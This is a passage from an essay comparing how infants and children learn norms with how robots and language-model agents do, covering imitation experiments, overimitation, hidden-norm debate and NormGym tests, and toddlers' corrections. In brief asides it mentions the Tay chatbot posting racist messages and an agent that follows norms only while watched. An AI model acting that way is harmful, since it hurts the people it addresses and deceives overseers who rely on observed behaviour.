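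Another remedy is for the robot to ask. In some of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the robot could ask a person up to three questions per site, and it asked when the probability that its best action was acceptable lay between 0.25 and 0.75. The same thresholds would make sense for the 20 blocks. After finding one forbidden block, the robot would put the chance that another owner's block was also forbidden at 0.5, so it would ask. It would put the chance for a second block of the same owner at 0.9 and leave that block alone.

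Zhang and colleagues compared their system, which combined memory of earlier corrections with broader rules, with one that used memory alone. They tested both at 150 simulated sites where every situation was new. Both systems could ask questions and began with four jobs in which they learned the verdict on every possible action. Their system made 11.1 wrong choices per 100 jobs, against 13.0 for memory alone, and asked fewer questions, 1.65 against 2.79 per site. In a small comparison with simulated robots, a language-model agent that could edit its own rules had the robot do the wrong thing 9 times in 120 jobs, against 13 for their system, but it asked 11 optional questions where their system asked 6.

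## Infants, a lamp and a forehead: what sharing a body tells the learner

Anyone who learns a rule by watching has to decide which parts of the action belong to the rule, and which people and objects it covers. For example, a guest taking off her shoes at the door may lean on the wall to keep her balance, but only taking off the shoes is the custom. A toddler who has wobbled on one leg has some chance of telling the two apart, while a robot on wheels has no such experience to draw on.

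Psychologists have studied the infant's side of this problem for more than 20 years using a lamp that an adult switches on with her forehead.

### The head-touch experiment

*Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2001) reports on 27 infants who watched an adult at a table with a touch-sensitive lamp. The adult said she was cold and asked for a blanket. For 13 infants, she laid it over her shoulders and left her hands free. For the other 14, she wrapped it around herself and held it shut with both hands. In both cases, she then bent forward and switched on the lamp with her forehead, three times. A week later, the infants had the lamp in front of them for 20 seconds. An infant counted as an imitator if it touched the lamp with its head or brought its head within 10 centimetres of it.

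Of the infants who saw the adult's hands free, 69% imitated the head touch, compared with 21% of those who saw the adult's hands full. (The 2001 paper prints 75% and 27%, but its count of 12 imitators fits the lower figures, which the researchers used later.) Forgetting does not explain the difference. Six of the 11 infants who saw full hands and did not imitate pointed at the adult, often smiling or giggling. Every infant pressed the lamp by hand at least once, and most of the imitators did so before they tried their heads.

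Gergely and colleagues explain the result by proposing that infants expect people to reach their goals in the most efficient way available. If an adult uses her head when her hands are free, she must have a reason, so the infant tries the head too. If she is clutching a blanket, she uses her head because she has to, and an infant with free hands has no need to copy her. On this account, the infant separately judges whether the action was sensible for the adult in her situation and whether it would be sensible for itself in its own.

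A robot that learns from people would have to make the same two judgments. To tell what a person chose from what circumstances forced on her, the robot must know what else she could have done. It must also know what would count as the same action for a machine with its parts before it can act on what it saw. Having a human body might help a child with either task.

### What else could explain the infants' choice

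Markus Paulus and colleagues, including Harold Bekkering from the original team, offered a simpler explanation in 2011. They argued that infants copy an action more readily when it matches something they can do themselves. An infant who bends down to a lamp puts both hands on the table for support. The adult with free hands also had her hands on the table, but the adult in the blanket did not.

*Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Paulus group tested this. In one version, a large button fastened the blanket and the adult's hands hung free underneath. In another, she held her hands in the air, and in a third, she rested each one on a ball on the table. Infants imitated most when her hands were on the table, even when they rested on balls. When the researchers later mounted the lamp so that infants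 could reach it without propping themselves up, the difference between free and full hands disappeared.

Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, object that infants may have thought the hidden hands were busy, and may not know what a button on a blanket does. This objection does not apply to the version with the balls, though an infant might reasonably think an adult can let go of a ball.

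The blanket may also have drawn infants' attention away from the adult's head. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, replicated the original result, then had the adult wear the blanket through a five-minute warm-up so that infants got used to it before she touched the lamp. Her hands were still occupied, but 73% of the infants now imitated her. If infants reason about efficiency, the longer warm-up should have made it more obvious that her hands were occupied, and fewer infants should have imitated her. The motor explanation fails here too, because her hands were never on the table. However, Buttelmann, Schieler and colleagues (2017), in *Infants' and adults' looking behavior does not indicate perceptual distraction*, tracked where infants and adults looked and did not find the distraction that the blanket explanation requires.

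| Study | Imitated after seeing free hands | Imitated after seeing full or covered hands |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely and colleagues | 69% | 21% |
| Beisert and colleagues | 71% | 29% |
| Beisert and colleagues, infants used to the blanket | not tested | 73% |
| Heimann and colleagues | 46% | 46% |

Heimann and colleagues tested 63 children and found no difference. The adult in their study never shivered or said she was cold, so the children may not have known why she was holding a blanket. But Gellén and Buttelmann (2017), in *Fourteen-month-olds adapt their imitative behavior in light of a model’s constraints*, replicated the effect with 82 infants. Each infant saw one unusual action done with free hands and another with full hands. The effect appeared only in infants who started with a lamp, not in those who started with a box that played a melody. Imitation also rose from the first trial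 to the second in both conditions, which none of the four explanations they compared had predicted.

In Király, Csibra and Gergely's *Beyond rational imitation*, two of the original researchers revise their account. They concede that the first version was impossible to refute because it treated both copying and not copying as signs of rationality. They repeated the experiment with 69 infants, and the adult either looked at the infant and called its name or ignored it. Infants imitated her more when her hands were free, but only if she had addressed them. The researchers now think that when an adult addresses infants, they treat the demonstration as a lesson in how to use the object, leaving out whatever her circumstances explain and learning the rest as part of the method.

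Three-year-olds seem to take a similar step from an action to a norm with the snail shell, but the older children did not need a lesson. Froese and Leavens (2014), in *The direct perception hypothesis*, suggest that a plainly deliberate action with no evident purpose already stands out as a likely convention. They accept that children who rely on this will sometimes be wrong.

The head-touch experiments therefore describe the problem usefully for robot designers but don't settle how infants solve it. Many infants copy selectively under the original procedure, but it is much less certain that they do so by reasoning about the adult's options.

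### Knowing what the demonstrator could have done

A child may have a human body and still not understand what other people can do with theirs. Paulus (2012), in *Is It Rational to Assume that Infants Imitate Rationally?*, cites a study in which children of two and a half had difficulty choosing the right helper, such as a tall rather than a small person to fetch something from a high cupboard, or a person with two hands rather than one to carry a basket with two handles. Paulus concludes that infants less than half that age cannot be comparing an adult's options. This conclusion may be too strong, since noticing that someone's hands are full is easier than choosing a helper.

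Infants can also judge efficiency in things that have no human body. Gergely and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which infants watched a small animated circle jump over an obstacle to reach a larger circle. When the obstacle was gone, 9- and 12-month-olds looked longer if the circle still jumped than if it went straight across, as though the needless jump surprised them. In *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants* (Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues, 2006), an adult moved a toy animal to an endpoint by an indirect action, with or without a barrier in the way. Infants copied the action more when no barrier had forced it.

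These findings support the reply that a robot could work out a person's constraints without sharing them. The arithmetic from the 20 blocks shows what the robot would need. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a learner starts out 10% confident that people are supposed to switch on this lamp with their heads. If the rule exists, the adult follows it 90% of the time. If it doesn't, she uses her head 2% of the time when her hands are free and 90% of the time when they are full.

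After one demonstration in which the adult's hands are free, the learner's belief in the rule rises from 10% to 83%. If her hands are full, it stays at 10%, because she would have used her head anyway. A learner that ignores her hands, and assumes that free and full hands are equally common, ends up at 18% in both cases, which is far too low when her hands are free and slightly too high when they are full. The calculation requires the learner to know about the adult's hands but doesn't use the learner's own.

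Children probably get some of this knowledge through their bodies. In *Advances in understanding the perception-production link*, Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff review experiments in which three-month-olds wore mittens with Velcro palms that let them pick up toys. Afterwards, the infants were more likely to register which object another person was reaching for. In other research they review, 14-month-olds who had probably walked very little could predict when a crawling toddler would reappear from behind a screen, but not when a walking one would. The reviewers caution that infants need not be replaying their own movements when they watch others. They may have learned from experience what reaching achieves, and a machine might be able to learn that from text or video.

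The robot will have more trouble with constraints that people seldom mention because a glance and a little experience are usually enough to recognize them. It can see that someone is clutching a blanket, but not that the floor is cold, that a bag has become heavy or that a man's knees hurt. If it misses these constraints, it will see deliberate actions with no apparent purpose, which Froese and Leavens consider the mark of a convention. For example, if an elderly visitor always sits down before taking off his shoes, the robot may add sitting down to the rule.

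### What the same action would be for another body

Once a robot has worked out that visitors must take off their shoes, it faces the correspondence problem. *Imitation in infancy* (Ray and Heyes, 2011) defines this as translating the sight of an action into matching movements of one's own.

Infants copy the head touch loosely. Of the 28 who imitated it in Király and colleagues' first experiment, only three used the forehead on their first attempt. Ten used the mouth, four the nose and three a cheek, while eight brought their heads close to the lamp without touching it. Because they had heads, as the demonstrator did, they could copy the idea of bringing head and lamp together without matching the details.

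The roboticists Chrystopher Nehaniv and Kerstin Dautenhahn formulated the problem for learners whose bodies differ from the demonstrator's. Such a learner has to find a sequence of its own actions that passes through corresponding stages. Which stages correspond depends on whether it is trying to match the movements, the resulting positions of body and objects, or the effects on the world. A wheeled delivery robot that watches guests take off their shoes would behave differently depending on which of these it tried to match, and it could also try to match the purpose of the custom.

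| What the robot tries to match | What it does at the door | When this is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The movement | Bends down and pulls at its base | Always, since nothing comes off |
| The resulting state: nothing from the street touches the floor | Covers its wheels or changes them | When the hosts would rather it stayed outside |
| The effect: a clean floor | Wipes its wheels, but only if they are dirty | When guests must take off even clean shoes |
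| The purpose: respect for the house | Asks the hosts what they would like | When the hosts only care about mud |

A child who copies guests taking off their shoes complies with the custom whether the reason is dirt or respect, and can learn the reason years later. A robot with a different body often can't copy the action, so it needs to know the reason before it can act, and one demonstration rarely shows the reason. This is a serious limit on the comparison with children.

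More observations would help if they came from the right people. If a guest takes off spotless shoes, that is evidence that the custom is not only about dirt. A visitor in a wheelchair would be even more informative, because the robot could see whether the hosts wipe the wheels, put down a mat or wave the visitor in.

A humanoid robot has a body more like a person's. It has feet, so it can wear slippers or overshoes, and it could bend down and touch a lamp with its forehead. But its limits are still different from a person's. It does not feel the cold, it may be unable to stand on one leg, and its forehead may contain its cameras. A designer could therefore copy the guests' actions more directly but would still have to tell the robot which movements matter.

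What a robot learns from a video of a person depends heavily on which parts of the demonstration it is made to match. In *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap with Sim-to-Real RL using One Human Demonstration* (2025), Lum, Lee and colleagues trained a robot hand from a single video. Their system extracts the path of the object and the position of the person's hand just before contact. The robot then practises in simulation, earning a reward for moving the object along the same path, and is free to find movements that suit its own body. *Phantom* (2025), by Lepert, Fang and Bohg, keeps more of the person's movement. The system estimates the hand's actions, erases the human arm from the video and draws a robot arm in its place.

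Both approaches suit physical skills, which is what the researchers built them for. Norms, however, are often about how an action is done rather than its result. If a robot were rewarded only for what happens to the lamp, the reward would not favor using the head over a hand, even if custom required it. A robot that reproduced the movement would use its head after both demonstrations, including the one in which the adult had no choice. To do what Gergely and colleagues think infants do, either system would also need a model of what the adult could have done instead.

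### Whether the norm applies to the robot at all

A child mostly learns the norms of a group that it will belong to, and infants seem to favour teachers from that group. In *Selective Imitation of In-Group Over Out-Group Members in 14-Month-Old Infants* (Buttelmann, Zmyj and colleagues, 2013), an adult told 66 infants a story in their native language or a foreign one and then demonstrated a new action. The infants were more likely to imitate the adult who spoke their language. Altınok, Király and Gergely, in *The Propensity to Learn Shared Cultural Knowledge from Social Group Members*, describe earlier research in which 14-month-olds showed the same preference when they saw the head touch on video. A follow-up with slightly older infants found the preference again only on video, so it may not be a general feature of how infants learn. Even without this preference, a child who copies the adults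 around it is usually copying people whose place it will later take.

A robot has no such assurance, because people may expect it to act differently from the person it is watching. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues asked 316 people in two online experiments about a dilemma in which either a human or a robot could save several people by sacrificing one. Participants had a stronger expectation that the robot would make the sacrifice, and they blamed the robot more than the human for not making it. A robot that had learned from human examples not to make the sacrifice would have followed the human norm and still been blamed more than a person.

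A robot's appearance may alter this double standard. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues showed participants a picture of the robot in the story. Participants' judgments followed a similar pattern for a humanoid robot and a human, but a different one for a mechanical-looking robot. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (2021), Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz found that people in the United States and Japan placed similar blame on robots that failed to act. Humanoid robots may therefore narrow the gap in expected norms as well as in movement, although judgments about imaginary deaths are weak evidence of what people want from a household robot.

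Household norms can differ by role even when the action is the same. Family members may read a letter left open on the table or walk into the living room during an argument, but they might object if a robot with a camera did either. The robot could not learn this from the family's constraints or movements, however well it interpreted them, because the family's behaviour is evidence of what relatives may do. Malle and colleagues' proposal, described earlier, addresses this problem directly by giving a robot a starting set of norms for its role. The robot could also watch how the family treats a cleaner or a lodger, whose position is closer to its own, and ask before assuming that it may do what a relative may do.

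## Needless actions copied by children and by language models

A learner that watches the right people still has to separate what they require of one another from what they happen to do. Suppose everyone in a family taps the lid of the glass biscuit jar before opening it. The tap might loosen the lid, the family might expect visitors to do it too, or one person might have started doing it years ago and the others picked it up. Many children would copy the tap even if they could see that it made no difference, a tendency psychologists call overimitation.

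Many norms seem as needless to a newcomer as the tap on the jar. A child who copies seemingly needless actions will therefore pick up norms, along with many actions that nobody requires. In 2026, researchers gave language-model agents a similar problem, and many of the agents also copied more than they needed to.

### The puzzle box and three explanations

In the experiment that started this research, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young children and chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a box. They used two boxes, identical except that one was opaque and the other transparent, and the demonstrator performed the same actions on both, including some useless ones (Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker, 2014, *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children*). With the opaque box, the children and chimpanzees couldn't see which actions were useless,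 and both copied everything. With the transparent box, the chimpanzees dropped the useless actions, but the children kept copying them.

Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil proposed that children automatically treat whatever an adult deliberately does to an object as necessary for the result. Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021) note in *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* that this would explain why children copy useless steps even under time pressure. In a milder version, children copy everything at first and learn from experience to drop the useless steps. This would be sensible, since wasting a few seconds on useless steps is better than missing the reward by skipping a necessary one.

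Children do seem to make causal mistakes of this kind. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* reports that children copied a needless action less when the adult used a different tool for it than for the useful one. Children may assume that everything done with a tool that has just worked is useful. But mistaken beliefs cannot explain all overimitation. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, the objects were familiar and the tasks easy to understand, yet 62% of the children copied a needless action at least once, and older children did so more. Children who copied an action also rated it as more irrational than the other children did.

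Ben Kenward, Markus Karlsson and Joanna Persson argue that children who copy a needless action are learning a norm, and copy it because they think one ought to do it. Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz (2025) report in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* that children between 3 and 6 copy more needless actions when an adult uses normative language than when the adult talks about getting a result. Rizvanović and colleagues expected a similar effect if two people coordinated a needless action, because this would make it look more like a convention. However, the 101 children they tested copied coordinated and uncoordinated actions at similar rates.

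Harriet Over and Malinda Carpenter emphasise an affiliative motive, the wish to be liked by, similar to or accepted by another person or a group. They argue that children drop the useless steps when they mainly want the reward and keep them when they mainly want to connect with the demonstrator. In an experiment that Rizvanović and colleagues describe, children aged 4 and 5 saw one adult open a puzzle box efficiently and another do it inefficiently. The children were more likely to use the inefficient method if the adult who had demonstrated it was in the room. When alone, they tended to use the efficient one.

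Stefanie Keupp and colleagues found in 2016 that preschoolers copied needless actions less when copying meant a material loss. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) rely on this result in *Reading the Room*. The norm and affiliation explanations can both account for it, since the children may have weighed a rule, or the demonstrator's approval, against what they would lose. It is harder to explain if children automatically believe that every step is necessary, because a step they need for the reward would usually be worth the loss.

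### Copying someone who has just behaved badly

If children copy to be like the demonstrator, they should copy less from someone they dislike. Schleihauf and Hoehl tested this with 61 five-year-olds in a German city. Each child sat colouring with three adults. One adult tore up another's picture, and the third comforted the victim and gave her a new one. Then either the helper or the adult who tore the picture showed the child how to fish a marble out of a transparent box with a magnetic rod, adding four useless actions. She told the child to do it however they liked, and both remaining adults left the room. Another 28 children tried the box without seeing a demonstration.

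The table shows the share of children who performed each useless action.

| Useless action | No demonstration | After the helper | After the adult who tore the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a lever on the box | 50% | 57% | 58% |
| Pressing a button on the box | 11% | 82% | 67% |
| Tapping the rod against the palm | 0% | 54% | 24% |
| Clapping | 0% | 21% | 12% |
| Average number, out of four | 0.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

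Pushing the lever is poor evidence of imitation, since half the children did it without a demonstration. The button is better evidence, and most children copied it even from the adult who had behaved badly. Overall, Schleihauf and Hoehl found no significant difference in how much children copied the helper and the other adult. The gap was largest for tapping the rod against the palm, where liking the adult may have mattered, but one such gap among four actions is weak evidence of that.

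In the next round, the other adult took the marble out directly, without the useless actions, and the child had another turn alone. Copying fell to an average of 1.2 useless actions among children who had first watched the helper, and to 1.0 among those who had first watched the adult who tore the picture. Only the first group still performed significantly more useless actions than children who had seen no demonstration. Schleihauf and Hoehl conclude that children first copy without much thought, especially actions that touch the box, and that social motives influence copying once children know of another way. However, the two groups did not differ significantly when compared directly. The experiment gives better evidence for unthinking copying than for a later effect of liking.

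Other researchers have tried to strengthen the affiliative motive instead. In *Observing third-party ostracism enhances facial mimicry in 30-month-olds* (de Klerk, Albiston and colleagues, 2020), toddlers copied facial movements more after watching other people being excluded. This supports a link between wanting to belong and copying, but mimicking a face is very different from learning a rule. The effect also seems to vary between children. In *Five-year-olds' facial mimicry following social ostracism is modulated by attachment security* (Vacaru, van Schaik and colleagues, 2020), it depended on how securely attached the child was. Exclusion also does not strengthen every kind of friendly behaviour. *Priming third-party social exclusion does not elicit children's inclusion of out-group members* (Stengelin, Toppe and colleagues, 2022), a study of 186 children in three societies, found that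 watching exclusion did not make children more inclusive towards another group.

### Children who do not overimitate

Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality*, question the affiliative explanation more broadly. They are responding to the theory that only humans evolved the skills and motives for sharing goals and states of mind. Supporters of the theory cite overimitation as evidence, arguing that apes drop useless steps because they care only about the food, while children keep them to show that they are like the demonstrator.

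Sauciuc and Persson accept that nobody has found overimitation in apes, but it is also nearly absent among Aka children, who grow up in a hunter-gatherer society in the Congo Basin. Aka adults do overimitate, and so do children of the neighbouring Ngandu, who farm. Aka children mostly see tools whose workings are obvious, and Aka adults rarely tell anyone what to do, whereas the Ngandu enforce differences of age and rank. Sauciuc and Persson suggest that children overimitate where tools are hard to understand or where adults expect them to conform.

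Studies of Western children fit this suggestion. These children copy few needless actions if the experimenter leaves the room, and copy less from other children unless the situation looks like play. In one experiment, children stopped overimitating when the experimenter announced that the experiment was over. A child would behave this way whether they were complying with an adult's expectations or wanted the adult's affection. Sauciuc and Persson accept that conformity may involve a wish to affiliate, but argue that current evidence cannot show whether the child wants some benefit for itself or cares about the other person.

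People sometimes overimitate without an audience. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports high rates of overimitation among children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment and had no social interaction with the person they copied. The five-year-olds with the marble box also copied when alone. Each explanation probably holds for some children in some situations, so overimitation is a poor single mechanism for a designer to copy. The evidence from Aka children suggests that a young learner can do without it, though these children also grow up with fewer enforced rules than most.

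### A debate with a hidden entry rule

Wynn and colleagues gave language-model agents a problem much like the biscuit jar. Two established agents, both running GPT-5 Nano, discuss hard multiple-choice questions, and a newcomer running the small model Gemma 3 4B tries to join in. The established agents follow a hidden norm, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji, beginning each message with the invented word "gramblix" or writing "drendal" in place of "and". They share their answers and reasoning with the newcomer if its last message follows the norm. Otherwise, it receives only "No response." The researchers used 48 such norms and made them arbitrary so that the newcomer could not know them from its training.

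The newcomer goes through 50 questions, with three rounds of discussion for each. It mostly watches at first and gradually takes part more. Learning the norm helps because the newcomer answers more questions correctly when it can read the others' reasoning.

In the simplest version, called the memory-only baseline, the newcomer has a record of its last ten discussions, including its own messages and the replies. Its accuracy stayed below 30%, and it rarely followed the norm, even when Claude Sonnet replaced the small model. Wynn and colleagues conclude that an agent needs some component dedicated to norms. But the newcomer's instructions were to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others were unwilling to engage, with no mention of a norm. An agent could reasonably respond by being more polite or explaining its answer better, and would have little reason to try a lightning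 bolt.

Wynn and colleagues then added a normative module, a separate step in which a language model edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four designs:

- **Direct Edit** gives the model earlier conversations and asks it to make the message consistent with their patterns.
- **Infer + Edit** has the model write down the norm in a sentence or two and then apply it.
- **Contrastive** compares the established agents' messages with newcomer messages that they refused to answer, and looks for the simplest rule that explains the difference.
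- **Theory of Mind** also keeps notes on what each established agent seems to believe about the norm and whether it is enforcing it.

The modules greatly increased norm-following, but some of the gain may come from hints the researchers gave the model. In the three modules that state a rule, they told the model that a hidden norm existed, and in two of those they also suggested looking for things like required words, symbols and formatting. The three-year-olds with the snail shell had no such hints.

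The results also depended on the model inside the module. With Gemma 4 31B, the newcomer followed the norm about 69% of the time on average, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 Nano. Success could depend on trivial details, too. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B followed the rule 62% of the time when the required opening word was "gramblix", but only 1.6% of the time when it was "zorbax". A learner that understood the idea of a compulsory opening word should do about equally well with either.

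### Quirks that nobody enforces

In the next experiment, the established agents also had personal quirks, such as using a star symbol or the word "side", but no agent refused to answer a message that lacked them. Wynn and colleagues counted every interaction in which the newcomer copied at least one quirk. Combinations of module and model that followed the norm better also copied quirks more often. Many combinations copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. The two designs that focus most on sanctions, Contrastive and Theory of Mind, copied quirks somewhat less often.

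The rules the modules wrote had the same problem. In one case, the real norm was to include a lightning bolt. The Theory of Mind module found it, but also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". It also assigned purposes to the two symbols, with the lightning bolt marking paragraphs and the star marking secondary points. In another case, the real norm was to include a star, but the Contrastive module wrote a rule that required only "velmish".

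Copying quirks is hardly a failure to follow instructions for Direct Edit, because the researchers asked it to match the patterns in the conversations. Copying everything is also a safe way for every design to gain access as long as quirks carry no penalty, because a message that contains the norm and all the quirks will always get an answer. But the newcomer can't learn from that answer which part of the message mattered.

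To find out which feature the norm requires, the newcomer would have to leave some features out. If it had narrowed the norm down to one of four features, it could send a message with only two of them, and the response would show which pair contains the required one. A second message, with one feature from that pair, would identify it. This test would risk at most two refusals in as many as 150 rounds. None of the four modules plans such a test. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should ask whether the others would still have refused a message without a particular behaviour. Children who copy everything and refine later also have to omit a step before they can learn that it was unnecessary.

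### When copying uses up the words

Wynn and colleagues also set up the task so that copying left less room for other content. They limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and gave the established agents longer quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or writing a sequence of alliterative sentences from A to Z. Both the newcomer and its module knew about the limit. A selective learner would drop the sonnet and use its words for the answer and the norm.

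Accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly all combinations of module and model. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the modules, lost more than half of both its task performance and its norm-following with every design. The combinations that had copied the most quirks before had the largest falls. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the agents kept copying when it hurt them, unlike the preschoolers in Keupp's study.

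This conclusion is plausible, but it rests mainly on the drops in performance. Long quirks could also have made the norm harder to find, since a single lightning bolt is easy to miss in a conversation full of sonnets. And a model might keep some long quirks because they seem useful in a debate, such as laying out the reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. Counting how often the newcomer copied each long quirk, with and without the word limit, would show more directly whether their length made it selective.

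Children are not always as selective as this comparison suggests. Turner and colleagues showed three-year-olds videos of four adults getting a toy out of an apparatus by one method and a fifth adult using another. The group's method included inefficient actions and took 3.6 times as long on average. The group then reacted to the fifth adult with approval, disapproval or no emotion, but the children preferred the group's method regardless. With only 11 children for each reaction, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Still, these children gave more weight to what most people did than to what people approved of, so they might also struggle to tell a shared habit from an enforced norm.

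### A model that mostly ignored a shared habit

A stronger language model did better in a different test. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a world where a newcomer moves around places such as a café or a bank. The newcomer has its own tasks, such as reaching a seat and then leaving, while the other agents follow a hidden norm. The norm may forbid a particular door or allow movement only on even-numbered turns. When any agent breaks it, a red X visible to everyone appears on that agent for one turn.

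To check whether GPT-5.6 Sol was merely imitating, Li and colleagues took eight norms on which it had scored 100%, meaning that it completed its tasks without breaking the norm. They gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody sanctioned. The other agents all left by the same door if the norm concerned how or when to move, and alternated between moving and waiting if it concerned doors, seats or zones.

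GPT-5.6 Sol kept its perfect score on six of the eight norms and never mistook the added habit for the norm itself. It scored lower on the two norms that forbade a door. In one of these cases, it explained the other agents' added pauses with false rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the forbidden door.

False norms were common even without added habits. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to split each model's final description of the norm into separate rules and classify them. For Claude Opus 5, which had the best overall score, 43% of the rules were neither part of the real norm nor implied by it. For example, it correctly described a queue that bent to the left, but added an exit route and areas that agents had to keep clear. A model can therefore score well despite inferring several false norms, as long as these do not interfere with its task.

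### Why the results differ

The debate and the NormGym test differ in more than the model.

| | Debate with quirks | NormGym habit test |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | Gemma 3 4B, with a module running another model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Who has the unenforced behaviour | Individual established agents | All the other agents |
| Sanction | "No response." to the whole message | A red X on the agent that broke the norm |
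| What the main measure counts | Copying any quirk | Finishing the task without breaking the norm |
| Norms | Drawn from a list of 48 | Eight that the model had already mastered |

Model size probably explains some of the difference. Most of the models in the debate were small, so their results do not set a limit for language models in general. But size alone did not help within the debate, where the models that followed the norm best also copied the most quirks. The NormGym test was also easier for GPT-5.6 Sol than a test on randomly selected norms would have been, because it used norms on which the model had a perfect score.

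The feedback seems at least as important. A newcomer in NormGym tests the other agents' habit of pausing at every other step just by walking normally, and soon learns that it does not get an X for this. In the debate, a newcomer that leaves out both the norm and the quirks gets no answer and cannot tell which omission caused the refusal. If its module then adds everything, it gets an answer but still cannot tell which addition was needed. The modest improvement in the modules that compare refused messages with accepted ones also suggests that information about sanctions helps.

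Scoring also differs between NormGym and the debate. A newcomer that copied the pauses in NormGym would take longer, but it could still finish its task without breaking the norm and receive a perfect score. The same behaviour in the debate would count as overimitation. GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore have copied some harmless habits and still produced these results. To distinguish between the explanations, researchers could put GPT-5.6 Sol in the debate and count how often smaller models pause in NormGym.

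### What a wish to belong can and cannot replace

A child's desire to bond with someone can determine whom the child copies. The four- and five-year-olds who used the inefficient method when its demonstrator was in the room were responding to the person as well as the puzzle. But this desire is not a good way to find norms, because a child who wants to be like a friend has as much reason to copy the friend's quirks as the group's rules.

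A program can separate norms from quirks without wanting to be like anyone. In the debate, both established agents followed the norm, but each quirk belonged to only one of them, so comparing the two would have filtered out much of the irrelevant behavior. This comparison fails when everyone has the same habit, as in NormGym. The learner then has to see what happens when someone breaks it.

The affiliative motive may also help a child stop copying. A child who copies to please an adult can stop when the adult leaves, or when the burden of copying outweighs the adult's approval. An agent rewarded with access could in principle learn a more precise rule, which is to omit any action that isn't needed for access. The agents in the debate did not find this rule because they did not test omissions systematically, and because giving better answers did not train the model, which relied on its instructions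 and its record of earlier discussions. The newcomer benefited from access, but that benefit did not automatically strengthen the behaviour that had led to it.

General instructions did not solve this problem either. The instructions for the Contrastive module asked for the minimal rule that would explain why the others had refused to answer, yet its rules still included quirks. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, the model completed its tasks without breaking the norm in 90.7% of runs on the familiar layout, up from 44.0% when it had to learn the norm. Stating the norm replaces much of what a child must infer, but somebody has to know the local norm and think to mention it.

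Even when alone with the marble box, children who had seen the useless actions did between 1.0 and 1.5 more of them on average than children who had not. They may have wanted to be like the adult, accepted a norm or copied without thinking. An agent that follows a norm only to gain access has no reason to continue once access no longer depends on it. By Malle and colleagues' definition, such an agent would not be complying even while it behaved correctly, because it would not be acting on the community's demand. Neither the debate nor NormGym tests whether a newcomer complies when unobserved, since both check the newcomer's behaviour throughout.

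A designer could instruct an agent to follow the community's norms whether or not anyone is checking, and the agent would not need to like anybody to do so. But it would also follow norms that it wrongly believed the community had. Claude Opus 5, for example, might avoid areas it mistakenly thought were forbidden when nobody was there to tell it that they were open. A child who stops copying when the adult leaves the room may be abandoning a real norm, but also has a chance to discover that a step was never required.

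## Toddlers at home and the Tay chatbot: how the people around a learner treat its mistakes

A learner sometimes has to make mistakes in front of other people to find out that a step was never required, or that a rule covers only one person's belongings. How those people react affects how much more it can learn. Parents scold a toddler who bites his sister, but he stays with the family and can keep learning from them. When the chatbot Tay began posting racist messages in 2016, Microsoft switched it off less than a day after its release.

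### Ten corrections an hour

Dahl (2016), in *Mothers’ Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, counted how often toddlers in 26 American families did something that their mothers criticised or tried to stop. An observer filmed each family at home for two and a half hours when the child was 14 months old, and most of them again at 19 and 24 months. Over the 72 visits, the toddlers did such things 1,861 times, or 10.3 times an hour.

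At that rate, a toddler who spent five hours a day with a parent would receive nearly 19,000 corrections a year. The real number may well be lower, because Dahl scheduled every visit to include a mealtime and chose only children with an older sibling at home. But even a quarter of that estimate would be far more feedback than Tan's robot got from its twenty blocks.

Dahl sorted the transgressions into harm to others (such as hitting or biting), danger to the child (such as climbing on furniture) and inconvenience (such as spilling food).

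| | Harm to others | Danger to the child | Inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all transgressions | 6% | 38% | 56% |
| Child had already done it at least once when the mother first stepped in | 33% | 7% | 10% |
| Commands that were direct ("Don't hit your brother") | 90% | 76% | 73% |
| Mother tried to distract the child | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| Mother compromised or gave in | 3% | 7% | 10% |
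| Child obeyed the first intervention | 59% | 42% | 46% |

Most of these corrections are very little trouble for the family. Mothers usually stepped in before the child had done anything, and parents can prevent many of the worst accidents with baby gates and locked cabinets. If words fail, a mother can pick the child up. Mothers used some physical force, such as holding the child back, in 31% of cases of harm or danger. Nobody can lift a heavy robot out of the way, so a household that wanted to correct one as casually would need substitutes, such as a stop button and limits on the robot's speed and strength.

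A single correction often gave the child little information. Mothers gave a reason in only 41% of cases. In 30% to 40% of cases, even the adult observers, who could replay the video, were unsure why the mother had intervened and had to phone her to ask. A toddler must often be in the same position as the robot that hears only "No!", but the toddler will hear many more corrections within the week, in slightly different circumstances.

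### Harm, danger and convention

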